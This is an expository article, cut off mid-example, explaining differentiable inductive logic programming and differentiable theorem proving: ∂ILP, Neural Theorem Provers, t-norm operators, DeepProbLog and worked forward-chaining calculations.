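# Differentiable inductive logic programming and differentiable theorem proving

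## Logic programs, rule learning and the obstacle to gradient descent

Differentiable inductive logic programming and differentiable theorem proving are closely related branches of machine learning. In both, programs learn if-then rules about relations, such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y", by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. In ordinary logic, a rule either applies or does not. The differentiable methods replace this yes-or-no step with a continuous calculation that training can adjust a little at a time.

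The two founding designs are differentiable ILP (∂ILP) and the Neural Theorem Prover (NTP). *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) introduced ∂ILP, which starts from known facts and works forwards to their consequences. *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) introduced the NTP, which starts from a question and works backwards to the facts that would answer it. Both aimed to combine the strengths of logic and neural networks. People can read learned rules, and the rules often hold far beyond the examples that produced them. Neural networks tolerate wrong labels and accept raw inputs such as pixels, but they generalise less reliably. Evans and Grefenstette cite networks that learned to add 10-digit numbers and could cope with 20 digits, but deteriorated at 100.

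### Atoms, rules and facts

Abe is the father of Homer, and Homer is a parent of Bart. A logic program can record this, together with a rule about grandfathers, in three lines:

```
father(abe, homer)
parent(homer, bart)
grandfather(X, Y) ← father(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)
```

The words father, parent and grandfather are predicates, which stand for relations. The lower-case names abe, homer and bart are constants, which stand for particular things, and the capital letters are variables, which can stand for anything. Constants and variables are terms. An atom is a predicate applied to terms, such as parent(Z, Y). An atom with no variables is called a ground atom.

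The first two lines are facts, ground atoms that the program takes as true. The third is a rule, or clause. The atom to the left of the arrow is the head, and the atoms to the right are the body. The comma means "and", so the head is true whenever all the body atoms are true. Replacing X with abe, Z with homer and Y with bart turns both body atoms into known facts, so grandfather(abe, bart) follows. Logicians call such a replacement a substitution and write it {X/abe, Z/homer, Y/bart}. Any atom the program cannot derive counts as false.

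Neither founding system uses function symbols, which build new terms from old ones. A constant c and a function symbol f give f(c), f(f(c)), f(f(f(c))) and so on, so a program with such terms can keep deriving new atoms forever. Datalog is the language of facts and rules without function symbols, and a Datalog program has only finitely many possible ground atoms. With d constants, a predicate of k arguments has at most d^k of them (Krötzsch, 2025, *Modern Datalog*). The family program has three constants and three two-place predicates, so it has at most 3 × 3² = 27. A procedure that applies the rules repeatedly always stops, because each round either adds atoms from this finite set or adds nothing and ends the procedure. (Every variable in a rule's head must also occur in its body, or the rule could produce atoms outside the set.) Without function symbols, however, the language is not Turing-complete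 (Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton, 2020, *Turning 30*), so there are computations that no Datalog program can carry out.

### Forward and backward chaining

The round-after-round procedure is forward chaining. Evans and Grefenstette illustrate it with three points joined in a cycle, and two rules for when one point is connected to another:

```
edge(a, b)    edge(b, c)    edge(c, a)
rule 1:  connected(X, Y) ← edge(X, Y)
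rule 2:  connected(X, Y) ← edge(X, Z), connected(Z, Y)
```

Rule 2 is recursive because the same predicate appears in its head and its body. Inference starts from the three edges, and each round applies both rules in every possible way to all the facts known so far.

| Round | New atoms |
|---|---|
| 1 | connected(a, b), connected(b, c), connected(c, a) |
| 2 | connected(a, c), connected(b, a), connected(c, b) |
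| 3 | connected(a, a), connected(b, b), connected(c, c) |
| 4 | none |

In round 2, for example, edge(a, b) and connected(b, c) give connected(a, c). By round 3 the program has derived all nine possible "connected" atoms, and round 4 adds nothing new.

Backward chaining begins at the other end, with a query, and looks for rules and facts that would prove it. The basic operation is unification: finding a substitution that makes two atoms identical. The query connected(a, c) unifies with the head connected(X, Y) under {X/a, Y/c}. The atoms edge(a, Z) and edge(b, c) do not unify, because a and b are different constants and no choice of Z can repair that. When a query unifies with the head of a rule, the atoms in the body become new queries. Here is the search tree for connected(a, c), with fresh variable names each time a rule comes into use:

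```
connected(a, c)
├─ rule 1: edge(a, c)                        fails: no such fact
└─ rule 2: edge(a, Z), connected(Z, c)
   └─ Z = b: connected(b, c)
      ├─ rule 1: edge(b, c)                  succeeds: a fact
      └─ rule 2: edge(b, V), connected(V, c)
         └─ V = c: connected(c, c)
            ├─ rule 1: edge(c, c)            fails: no such fact
            └─ rule 2: edge(c, W), connected(W, c)
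               └─ W = a: connected(a, c)     the original query again
```

One successful branch is enough to prove a query, but every body atom in that branch must be proved. Rocktäschel and Riedel therefore describe the procedure as two functions that call each other, OR, which tries the rules, and AND, which proves the atoms in a rule's body.

The guarantee of termination does not extend to naive backward chaining, as the bottom of the tree shows. A prover that tries rule 1 first finds the proof before it reaches the loop. But if the query is connected(a, d), where d is a fourth point without edges, the same prover goes from a to b to c and back to a forever. Backward provers therefore need a cycle check or a depth limit.

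Apart from such loops, forward and backward chaining derive the same conclusions from a program. A textbook chapter, *Datalog*, works one query both ways and reaches the same six-step proof. The amount of work differs, however. On the cycle, forward chaining derived nine atoms, only one of which answered the query, whereas the backward proof used only two edges. But Green, Huang and colleagues (2012) note in *Datalog and Recursive Query Processing* that forward chaining can use many database techniques that keep it efficient even when the data do not fit in main memory.

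### Learning rules from examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the task of finding rules from examples instead of having a person write them. In Evans and Grefenstette's formulation, an ILP problem consists of a set of background facts, a set of positive examples and a set of negative examples, all of them ground atoms. A solution is a set of rules that, together with the background facts, entails every positive example and none of the negative ones. In Datalog, rules and facts entail an atom if forward chaining can derive it from them.

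Their standard illustration is learning which numbers are even. The background facts are zero(0), succ(0, 1), succ(1, 2) and so on, where succ links each number to its successor. The positive examples are even(0), even(2), even(4) and so on, the negative examples even(1), even(3), even(5). One solution is:

```
even(X) ← zero(X)
even(X) ← even(Y), succ2(Y, X)
succ2(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y)
```

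Forward chaining derives even(0) in the first round, along with succ2(0, 2), succ2(2, 4) and the other pairs two apart. The second round adds even(2), and the third adds even(4). Recursion lets two short rules cover every even number among the constants. Without it, the learner would need a separate rule for each distance from zero, and its rules would not cover numbers larger than those in the examples.

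The predicate succ2 is an invented predicate, an auxiliary relation that the learner defines itself and that appears in neither the background facts nor the examples. It is needed partly because Evans and Grefenstette allow exactly two atoms in a rule body. With three, a learner could write even(X) ← even(Y), succ(Y, Z), succ(Z, X) and do without succ2. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, show a program from the system Metagol that instead defines "even" through an invented predicate that a human reader would recognise as "odd". Invention is hard because there are no examples of the new predicate. The learner has to decide when to introduce one and how many arguments it takes, and can judge the result only by how well it helps define the target predicate.

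The classical way to solve an ILP problem is to search a discrete space of rules. In a small example from Cropper and Dumančić, Alice and Bob are Lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. Alice is happy and the other three are not. The table lists six candidate bodies for a rule with the head happy(A), and the number of the four people each rule gets wrong.

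| Body of the rule | Derived as happy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| lego_builder(A) | Alice, Bob | 1 |
| estate_agent(A) | Claire, Dave | 3 |
| enjoys_lego(A) | Alice, Claire | 1 |
| lego_builder(A), estate_agent(A) | nobody | 1 |
| lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A) | Alice | 0 |
| estate_agent(A), enjoys_lego(A) | Claire | 2 |

A top-down system such as FOIL, which Ross Quinlan published in 1990, starts with general rules and adds conditions. For example, the body lego_builder(A) wrongly includes Bob, and adding enjoys_lego(A) excludes him. Adding conditions can only exclude more people, so the system can skip both longer rules that contain estate_agent(A), which already wrongly excludes Alice. Bottom-up systems start with particular examples and generalise from them.

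Other learners list all candidate rules in advance, give each an on/off flag, and use a general-purpose solver to set the flags. Twenty candidates give 2²⁰ possible programs, or about a million. To keep the space manageable, designers restrict the form of the rules with templates. One common template is P(A, B) ← Q(A, C), R(C, B), in which the learner chooses only the predicates P, Q and R.

Traditional ILP systems can prune well, but most assume that each background fact is simply true or false, and a fact read off a photograph is rarely that certain. A learner that works by gradient descent could take in uncertain facts and train together with the neural network that supplies them. This is a stronger reason to give up traditional ILP than Evans and Grefenstette's argument that it breaks down when examples carry wrong labels. Cropper and Dumančić call that a common misconception, citing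 Evans and Grefenstette's paper as an example, because most systems accept a rule that gets some examples wrong.

### Why the error has no useful gradient

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights, which are numbers, to reduce a loss, a single number that shrinks as the outputs approach the right answers. The gradient contains one derivative per weight, which measures how fast the loss would change if only that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of its derivative from each weight. For example, if the loss is (w − 3)² and w is 1, the derivative is 2(1 − 3) = −4. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 1.4 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. In a neural network, the loss is the result of a long series of calculations, and backpropagation computes all the derivatives efficiently by working back from the loss to the weights. It uses the chain rule to multiply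 the derivatives of the steps along each path, so one step with derivative zero makes the product for its whole path zero.

Logical inference is full of such steps. Suppose the rule is happy(A) ← lego_builder(A), and the missing condition enjoys_lego(A) has a parameter s between 0 and 1. The program includes the condition when s is above 0.5. At s = 0.30 the condition is excluded and the program makes one error, on Bob. Raising s to 0.31 leaves that error in place. The derivative is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where it doesn't exist because the error jumps from one to none. The gradient therefore can't be used to find the missing condition. A smoother measure of error would not help, because the derived atoms change only when s crosses 0.5. The same is true of a parameter that switches a whole rule on or off.

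Matching symbols raises the same difficulty. In the exact version of backward chaining that Rocktäschel and Riedel set out, unification compares two constants or two predicates and fails unless they are equal. The query grandpa(abe, bart) fails to match a rule for grandfather(X, Y) just as completely as it would fail to match a rule about neighbouring countries. Describing each predicate's meaning with a list of numbers doesn't help if the test is still for equality, because a small change in the numbers leaves two different symbols unequal.

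The remedy is to relax a discrete operation, replacing it with a continuous version that has gradients. This can be done at either of these two points. ∂ILP relaxes the choice of rules, replacing the flags with weights that form a probability distribution over the candidates. Suppose the correct rule for happy(A) has weight 0.6 and the rule with only lego_builder(A) has weight 0.4. Then happy(bob) receives the value 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and moving 0.01 of the weight to the correct rule lowers it to 0.39. Even this small shift toward the correct rule now reduces the error. A recent system, *ANDRE* (2026), applies the same idea within the rule body, making a soft choice for each predicate between including it, negating it and leaving it out.

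The NTP relaxes the comparison of symbols instead. It represents each predicate and constant by a learned vector (an embedding) and scores a match by how close the two vectors are, so a grandfather rule can help answer a grandpa query. Variable binding remains exact. With either relaxation, a derived atom has a numerical score instead of being simply true or false, so the "and" in a rule's body has to combine numbers, for instance by multiplying them.

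## Replacing true and false with numbers

For the "and" in a rule's body, most differentiable logic systems use a t-norm, a function that takes two numbers in [0, 1] and returns a number in the same range. Write x ∗ y for the result. A t-norm must meet four conditions:

- The order of the inputs makes no difference: x ∗ y = y ∗ x.
- Nor does the grouping: (x ∗ y) ∗ z = x ∗ (y ∗ z).
- Raising an input never lowers the result.
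- Combining a value with certain truth leaves it unchanged: x ∗ 1 = x.

The value of x ∗ 0 cannot exceed 1 ∗ 0, which is 0, so x ∗ 0 = 0. Every t-norm therefore agrees with ordinary "and" when both inputs are 0 or 1.

Each t-norm also has a matching "or". "x or y" is false only when x and y are both false, so if "not x" is 1 − x, the matching "or" is 1 − (1 − x) ∗ (1 − y). For the product, this is x + y − xy, called the probabilistic sum. The table shows the three standard pairs, with their values and partial derivatives at x = 0.3 and y = 0.6.

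| Operation | Formula | Value | Derivative for x | Derivative for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel "and" | min(x, y) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz "and" | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product "and" | xy | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gödel "or" | max(x, y) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz "or" | min(1, x + y) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Product "or" | x + y − xy | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Suppose training should raise the value of "x and y". Under the product, both inputs have a gradient, so both rise. Under the minimum, only the smaller input rises, because a small change in the larger one has no effect. The Łukasiewicz version stays at 0 until x + y exceeds 1, so neither input changes below that point. Evans and Grefenstette chose the product for ∂ILP because it gives both inputs a gradient, and it also did best in their experiments.

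The Łukasiewicz "and" gets worse with more inputs because its derivatives are zero more often. For n inputs, it is above zero only if their average exceeds (n − 1)/n. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) proved in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* that its derivatives are non-zero for only 1/n! of all possible combinations of input values, which is half of them for two inputs and 1 in 120 for five.

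The product's weakness is instead that its gradient is small when both inputs are small, which is when the "and" is furthest from true. Its derivative with respect to x is y, and its derivative with respect to y is x. At x = 0.1 and y = 0.2, these are 0.2 and 0.1, whereas the minimum has a derivative of 1 with respect to x.

Products also shrink over long chains. If ten atoms each have the value 0.9, their product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the derivative with respect to each atom is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If each has the value 0.5, the product is about 0.001 and each derivative is about 0.002, so a gradient step barely changes anything. The minimum would stay at 0.9 or 0.5 however long the chain, so *ANDRE* uses a soft version of it.

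Another remedy is to take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The derivative with respect to each input x is then 1/x, regardless of the other inputs. An atom at 0.5 has a derivative of 2 and an atom at 0.1 has a derivative of 10, so atoms with lower values get larger derivatives. But this works only for the outermost "and" in a formula, because the logarithm of a value below 1 is negative and no other connective could take a negative input.

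### Laws of logic that fail

In ordinary logic, "x and x" means the same as x, "x and not-x" is always false, and "x or not-x" is always true. No t-norm keeps all of these laws. Here are the values at x = 0.5:

| Expression | Value the law requires | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| x and not-x | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| x or not-x | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

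The minimum is the only t-norm that keeps the law that "x and x" equals x. To see this, suppose x ∗ x = x for every x, and take any y ≥ x. The conditions on t-norms give x = x ∗ x ≤ x ∗ y ≤ x ∗ 1 = x, so x ∗ y equals x, the smaller of the two. Under the minimum, however, a contradiction can have a value as high as 0.5.

When "and" is computed as a product, "x and x" equals x² instead of x. This affects ∂ILP because its rules must have two body atoms, so a rule with one condition repeats it, as in even(X) ← zero(X), zero(X). A condition with value 0.9 then contributes only 0.81. x² equals x if the facts are exactly 0 or 1, but not if they come from an uncertain image classifier.

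The product also breaks the distributive law. With x, y and z all at 0.5, "x and (y or z)" is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, while "(x and y) or (x and z)" is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.4375. So two ways of writing the same condition can have different values and gradients.

### Which operators train well

Van Krieken and colleagues tested the operators on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network with labels for only 1% of the training images. For the rest, the training signal came from logical rules, such as the rule that two images of a zero show the same digit. Without the rules, the network classified 95.2% of test images correctly. With the rules, and with every connective taken from the same t-norm, accuracy was 96.5% for the product, 95.3% for the minimum and 94.9% for Łukasiewicz.

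The choice of operator for "for all" mattered most. A rule about all pairs of images is a very long "and", with one input per pair. With the other operators held fixed, the logarithm of the product reached 96.3%, the minimum 86.6% and Łukasiewicz 78.2%. The minimum sends the whole gradient to the pair that violates the rule most, and that pair may be a genuine exception.

The ranking was reversed for the short "and" and "or" inside a rule. On a second task, about pairs of digits that add up to nine, Łukasiewicz operators reached 97.0% and the product only 20.3%. With few inputs, the Łukasiewicz gradient vanishes less often. So how well an operator works depends on its position in the formula and on the operators around it.

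Replacing "if" with a formula caused another difficulty. The product version of "if a then c" is 1 − a + ac. For example, the rule may be that all ravens are black, while the network classifies an object as a raven and not black. Training can satisfy the rule by raising "black" or lowering "raven". The formula gives both changes a derivative of the same size, even though lowering "raven" is usually correct because most objects are not ravens. In the digit experiment with product operators, 92% of the gradient went to lowering the condition, and 99% of that part was in the right direction, compared with 72% of the rest. ∂ILP does not need this operator because it calculates the head's value from the body instead of scoring the whole rule.

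Van Krieken and colleagues concluded that the product is the only standard t-norm that works well throughout a formula. Their best result, 98.0%, came from a mixture of operators that breaks the usual logical laws.

A later result changes the advice about the minimum. Van Krieken and colleagues had found that training with the minimum can get stuck. One example is "(a or b) and (not-a or c)" with a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The brackets are worth 0.4 and 0.6, so the gradient raises a to increase the lower one. Once a passes 0.5, the second bracket is lower and the gradient pushes a back down, so a hovers around 0.5, although setting a and c to 1 would satisfy the formula. From random starting points, training solved this formula 88.8% of the time.

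*Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search* (Daniele and van Krieken, 2025) shows that with the minimum and maximum, rounding the inputs to true or false gives the same answer as rounding the final result. The product lacks this property, because two inputs of 0.6 both round to true but their product, 0.36, rounds to false. The paper also proves that each gradient step on an unsatisfied formula of this kind pushes one variable, in one unsatisfied bracket, towards its opposite value. A simple puzzle solver works the same way and gets stuck in the same way.

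Their remedy, the Gödel Trick, adds random noise to the values at every step. In the example, the noise sometimes lifts c above not-a, and the gradient then raises c. They tested it on a public library of satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a given formula. On random problems, the product succeeded in 2.9% of runs, the plain minimum in 0.9%, and the minimum with uniformly distributed noise in 74.5%. On the ten other collections, the product scored 0.0%, while the minimum with noise solved some problems in eight.

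A gradient that reaches only one input is therefore no reason to reject the minimum, as long as training includes noise. But both sets of experiments used formulas fixed in advance, so they are weaker evidence about systems such as ∂ILP, which have to learn the rules themselves.

### Degrees of truth and probabilities

In fuzzy logic, a value of 0.7 for tall(anna) is a degree of truth, meaning that Anna is fairly tall. As a probability, 0.7 means that Anna either is or is not tall by some exact standard, and that there is a 70% chance that she is.

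T-norms suit degrees of truth, because fuzzy logic defines the value of "x and y" by the values of x and y alone. The probability of two events together also depends on how the events are related. On a single toss of a fair coin, heads and tails each have a probability of 0.5. The probability of "heads and heads" on that toss is 0.5, and the probability of "heads and tails" is 0. The inputs are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so no function of the two numbers can give both answers. Their product, 0.25, is correct for two separate coins because the tosses are independent. If two events have probabilities x and y, the probability of both can be anywhere from max(0, x + y − 1), the Łukasiewicz t-norm, to min(x, y), the Gödel t-norm.

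The same problem arises when a query has several proofs. Suppose two proofs both rely on one fact of probability 0.5 and are otherwise certain. Each proof has probability 0.5, and the probabilistic sum combines them into 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. But the proofs succeed or fail together because they depend on the same fact, so the correct probability is 0.5. Taking the maximum gives the correct answer here, but it would be wrong if the two proofs were independent, because the probability would then be 0.75.

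### Exact counting over possible worlds

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) combines neural networks with a logic language that calculates the probability of a query exactly. Each uncertain fact has a probability, which a neural network can supply. A possible world specifies which uncertain facts are true, and the probability of a query is the total probability of the worlds in which the rules derive it. If all the proofs of a query share a single uncertain fact with probability 0.5, there are two worlds, each with probability 0.5. The query is true only in the world where the fact is true, so its probability is 0.5 however many proofs use the fact.

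Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, work through a larger example, in which Mary calls if an alarm goes off and she hears it:

```
0.2 :: earthquake
0.1 :: burglary
0.5 :: hears_alarm(mary)
alarm ← earthquake
alarm ← burglary
calls(X) ← alarm, hears_alarm(X)
```

The three uncertain facts make eight possible worlds. Mary calls in the three where she hears the alarm and there is an earthquake alone (probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09), a burglary alone (0.04) or both (0.01), so the probability that she calls is 0.14. The two proofs have probabilities 0.10 and 0.05, and their probabilistic sum is 0.145. The error is small here because both proofs are unlikely.

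DeepProbLog does not list the worlds one by one. It first reasons backwards from the query to find the relevant rules and facts, and writes them as a formula: hears_alarm(mary) and (burglary or earthquake). It then compiles the formula into a circuit in which the alternatives of every "or" exclude each other, so that adding their probabilities is correct. One such circuit is:

hears × (earthquake + (1 − earthquake) × burglary) = 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14

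Because the circuit consists of additions and multiplications, its output has exact derivatives, 0.45 with respect to the probability of an earthquake and 0.4 with respect to that of a burglary. If a network supplies a probability, backpropagation continues into the network. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a digit classifier on pairs of images labelled only with the sum of their two digits. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog gave the correct sum for 97.2% of test pairs, against 93.5% for an ordinary network that predicted the sum directly. With 300 training pairs, the figures were 67.2% and 23.6%. However, a person had written the addition rule. DeepProbLog can fill marked gaps in a program, which is a narrower task than finding the rules from scratch.

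Exact counting can be slow, because thirty uncertain facts make more than a billion worlds. Compilation often avoids most of the work, but the general problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. In the addition task, preparing the circuit took 0.01 seconds per example, and evaluating the network and circuit took 0.002 seconds. In a simplified poker game, the largest program that Manhaeve and colleagues tried, these steps took 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. DeepProbLog saves time by storing circuits and reusing them with new probabilities. The addition task needs only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum. A system that learned rules from scratch would need circuits that covered all the candidate rules at once.

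Sampling is the usual way to reduce the computation required. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves that estimating the gradient is intractable in general, although it becomes easier as training proceeds. The paper's estimator, WeightME, needs only a constant number of samples for a guaranteed accuracy. The Gödel Trick also uses sampling. Each draw of noise, once rounded, is a possible world, and the share of draws that satisfy the formula estimates its exact probability. But Daniele and van Krieken caution that the trick does not estimate the gradient of that probability.

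Evans and Grefenstette write that the values in ∂ILP are "interpreted as probabilities". However, ∂ILP multiplies the values in a rule's body, takes the maximum over alternative derivations, and uses the probabilistic sum to add each round's conclusions to the earlier ones. They chose that sum because the maximum had impeded the gradient, not because the rounds are independent. As a result, the same evidence can count several times. Suppose a rule with weight 0.5 derives an atom from facts with value 1. Each round of forward chaining derives the atom again, and its value rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875, although the evidence has not changed. An intermediate value in ∂ILP is therefore better read as a score than as a probability. The distinction matters less if training drives the weights close to 0 or 1, where the different ways of combining values give nearly the same results.

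## Forward chaining with weighted rules in differentiable ILP

∂ILP is a continuous version of the exact method that generates every rule a template allows, gives each an on/off flag, and searches for flags that fit the examples. Evans and Grefenstette illustrate it with a chain of four points:

```
background facts:   p(a, b)   p(b, c)   p(c, d)
positive examples:  the six atoms q(X, Y) in which Y comes after X on the chain
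negative examples:  the other ten atoms q(X, Y) over a, b, c and d
```

The relation to learn, q, is the transitive closure of p, so q(X, Y) holds if one or more p-steps lead from X to Y. This is the same as the "connected" relation.

A rule template in ∂ILP specifies only how many variables the body may contain beyond those in the head, and whether the body uses only predicates from the background facts or must include one that the system is learning. Evans and Grefenstette give q two templates. The first allows no extra variables and only the predicate p. The second allows one extra variable, Z, and requires q in the body, which makes the rule recursive.

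Under the first template, the possible body atoms are p(X, X), p(X, Y), p(Y, X) and p(Y, Y). Every body has exactly two atoms, their order does not matter, and an atom may appear twice, so there are ten possible bodies. Two of these, p(X, X) repeated and p(Y, Y) repeated, leave out a variable that the head needs. That leaves eight rules:

```
1. q(X, Y) ← p(X, X), p(X, Y)      5. q(X, Y) ← p(X, Y), p(Y, X)
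2. q(X, Y) ← p(X, X), p(Y, X)      6. q(X, Y) ← p(X, Y), p(Y, Y)
3. q(X, Y) ← p(X, X), p(Y, Y)      7. q(X, Y) ← p(Y, X), p(Y, X)
4. q(X, Y) ← p(X, Y), p(X, Y)      8. q(X, Y) ← p(Y, X), p(Y, Y)
```

The second template yields 58 rules. With three variables there are nine atoms for p and nine for q, but q(X, Y) is the head and cannot appear in the body. One p atom and one q atom can combine in 9 × 8 = 72 ways, 41 of which contain both X and Y. Two q atoms can combine in 36 ways, 17 of which contain both.

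The correct program takes one rule from each list:

```
q(X, Y) ← p(X, Y), p(X, Y)
q(X, Y) ← p(X, Z), q(Z, Y)
```

The exact method adds the flag to the rule as a condition, so the first rule becomes q(X, Y) ← p(X, Y), p(X, Y), f4, where f4 is true if the rule is on. Exactly one flag must be on for each template, which gives 8 × 58 = 464 possible programs. A satisfiability solver then looks for flags that fit the examples. The correct pair above has alternatives, because the recursive rules with body q(X, Z), q(Z, Y) and with body q(X, Z), p(Z, Y) define the same relation.

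The requirement of two rules per predicate still accommodates predicates that need more or fewer. A predicate that needs three rules can have one ordinary rule and a second that calls an invented predicate, whose own two rules supply the rest. If one rule is enough, the second template can be empty. However, rules cannot mention constants, so a condition such as "X is 0" has to come from a background predicate like zero.

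### One weight for each pair of rules

∂ILP replaces the choice of a single program with a weighted mixture of all 464. It stores one weight, which can be any real number, for each pair of rules, in a table W with 8 rows and 58 columns. The softmax function turns these weights into probabilities:

P[j, k] = e^W[j, k] / (sum of e^W over all pairs)

The results are all positive and add up to 1. For example, if three pairs have weights 2, 1 and 0, then e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1 add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising one pair's weight increases its probability and lowers the probability of every other pair. Training starts from random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each pair's initial probability is 1/464 on average, or about 0.2%.

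A program with invented predicates has a separate table for each predicate. For even numbers, one table covers the pairs of rules for "even" and another covers the candidate definitions of the auxiliary predicate. The system has to learn both at once, because how useful a rule for "even" is depends on what the auxiliary predicate currently means.

Weighting each rule instead of each pair would take only 8 + 58 = 66 numbers, but Evans and Grefenstette tried this first and found that the model got stuck on harder tasks.

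Flags can also become continuous without making rules compete. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) includes a simplified ∂ILP-style learner that works out which points in a network can be reached from a starting point. Each candidate rule has its own weight between 0 and 1 and makes one point reachable if a particular neighbour is reachable. If two neighbours are certainly reachable and their rules each have weight 0.5, the point receives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. All the rules can be fully on together, whereas softmax makes the weights of the pairs in ∂ILP add up to 1. The simplified learner needs no rule templates because its candidates are links between particular points, not general rules with variables.

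### How a rule acts on a valuation

Forward chaining in ∂ILP works on a valuation, a vector that gives every ground atom a value between 0 and 1. The chain has four constants and two predicates with two arguments each, so there are 2 × 4² = 32 ground atoms. The vector has one more entry for ⊥, an atom that is always false. In the initial valuation, the three background facts have the value 1 and all other atoms have the value 0.

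Every candidate rule defines a function that takes a valuation and returns the values that the rule alone would derive from it in one round. The following example from Evans and Grefenstette uses the rule r(X, Y) ← p(X, Z), q(Z, Y) with two constants, a and b. The current values are:

| | (a, a) | (a, b) | (b, a) | (b, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

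Each head atom can be derived in two ways, one with Z = a and one with Z = b. The function multiplies the values of the two body atoms for each choice of Z and keeps the larger product.

| Head atom | With Z = a | With Z = b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(a, a) | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.18 |
| r(a, b) | 1.0 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 |
| r(b, a) | 0 × 0.1 = 0 | 0 × 0.2 = 0 | 0 |
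| r(b, b) | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | 0 |

The multiplication is the product t-norm, which passes a gradient to both body atoms. The maximum passes a gradient only to the derivation with the larger value. A small increase in q(b, a) therefore raises r(a, a) at a rate of 0.9, but a small increase in q(a, a) has no effect, because the derivation through Z = a has the smaller value.

Before training, the program numbers the ground atoms and lists, for every head atom, the pairs of body atoms that could derive it, so that it doesn't have to search for matching atoms each time it applies a rule. In the example, ⊥ is number 0, the four p atoms are 1 to 4, the four q atoms are 5 to 8 and the four r atoms are 9 to 12. The list for r(a, a) is (1, 5), (2, 7), which stands for p(a, a) with q(a, a) and p(a, b) with q(b, a). With more constants the lists get longer, since Z can be any of them. The program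 fills the lists for atoms that the rule cannot derive, such as the p and q atoms, with the pair (0, 0), which points to ⊥ twice and so gives 0 × 0 = 0. This padding makes all the lists the same length, so the program can store them in one array and apply a rule to every atom at once.

### From one round to a prediction

A round of inference combines the functions of all the candidate rules. If v is the current valuation, F_j and F_k are the functions of the two rules in a pair, and P is the table of probabilities, the whole calculation is:

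```
v = 1 for each background fact, 0 for every other atom
repeat T times:
    for each pair (j, k):   c[j, k] = max(F_j(v), F_k(v))
    b = sum over all pairs of P[j, k] × c[j, k]
    v = v + b − v × b
prediction for a target atom = its value in v
```

The maximum treats the two rules of a pair as alternatives, because a predicate holds if either rule derives it. The sum is a weighted average over all the candidate programs. If the system learns several predicates, it computes b separately for each and adds the results, which don't overlap because each is zero outside its own predicate.

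The last line of the loop merges the new conclusions with the old valuation by the probabilistic sum. Some merging is necessary because a rule's function returns only what follows in the current round. For example, if the rule is p(X) ← q(X) and the old valuation has p(b) at 0.9 and q(b) at 0.4, the function returns 0.4 for p(b) and 0 for q(b). Without merging, p(b) would fall from 0.9 to 0.4 and q(b) from 0.4 to 0. If the rule has probability 1, the merged values are 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.36 = 0.94 for p(b) and 0.4 for q(b).

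The number of rounds, T, limits the depth of recursion. On the four-point chain, the correct program derives q(a, b), q(b, c) and q(c, d) in the first round, q(a, c) and q(b, d) in the second, and q(a, d) in the third. With T = 2, the system could not derive q(a, d), whatever the weights. Evans and Grefenstette set T to 3 for this task.

The loss is the cross-entropy between predictions and labels, averaged over the examples. An atom with predicted value y contributes −ln y if it is a positive example and −ln(1 − y) if it is a negative one. A positive example contributes 0.11 when its predicted value is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.61 when it is 0.01. The loss covers only the target predicate, so the weights of an invented predicate change only through their effect on the target.

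Several parts of this design are discrete and have no gradient. Before training, a person chooses the templates, the invented predicates and T. The program then generates the rules, converts the background facts to zeros and ones, and builds the lists of matching atoms. These steps don't need gradients because they aren't part of the computation from the weights to the loss. That computation uses only softmax, list lookups, products, maxima, averages and the probabilistic sum, which all allow backpropagation. Training changes only the weights in the tables.

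The size of the tables depends on the predicates and templates, not on the number of constants, because each weight covers a pair of general rules that apply to all constants in the same way. To use the trained weights on a chain of ten points, the program only has to rebuild its lists of matching atoms and run more rounds. Evans and Grefenstette test their trained models this way, on background facts not used in training.

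### A training step in numbers

Suppose that only two of the 464 pairs remain in play, both for the four-point chain:

```
pair A:  q(X, Y) ← p(X, Y), p(X, Y)        q(X, Y) ← p(X, Z), q(Z, Y)
pair B:  q(X, Y) ← p(X, Y), p(X, Y)        q(X, Y) ← p(X, Y), q(Y, X)
```

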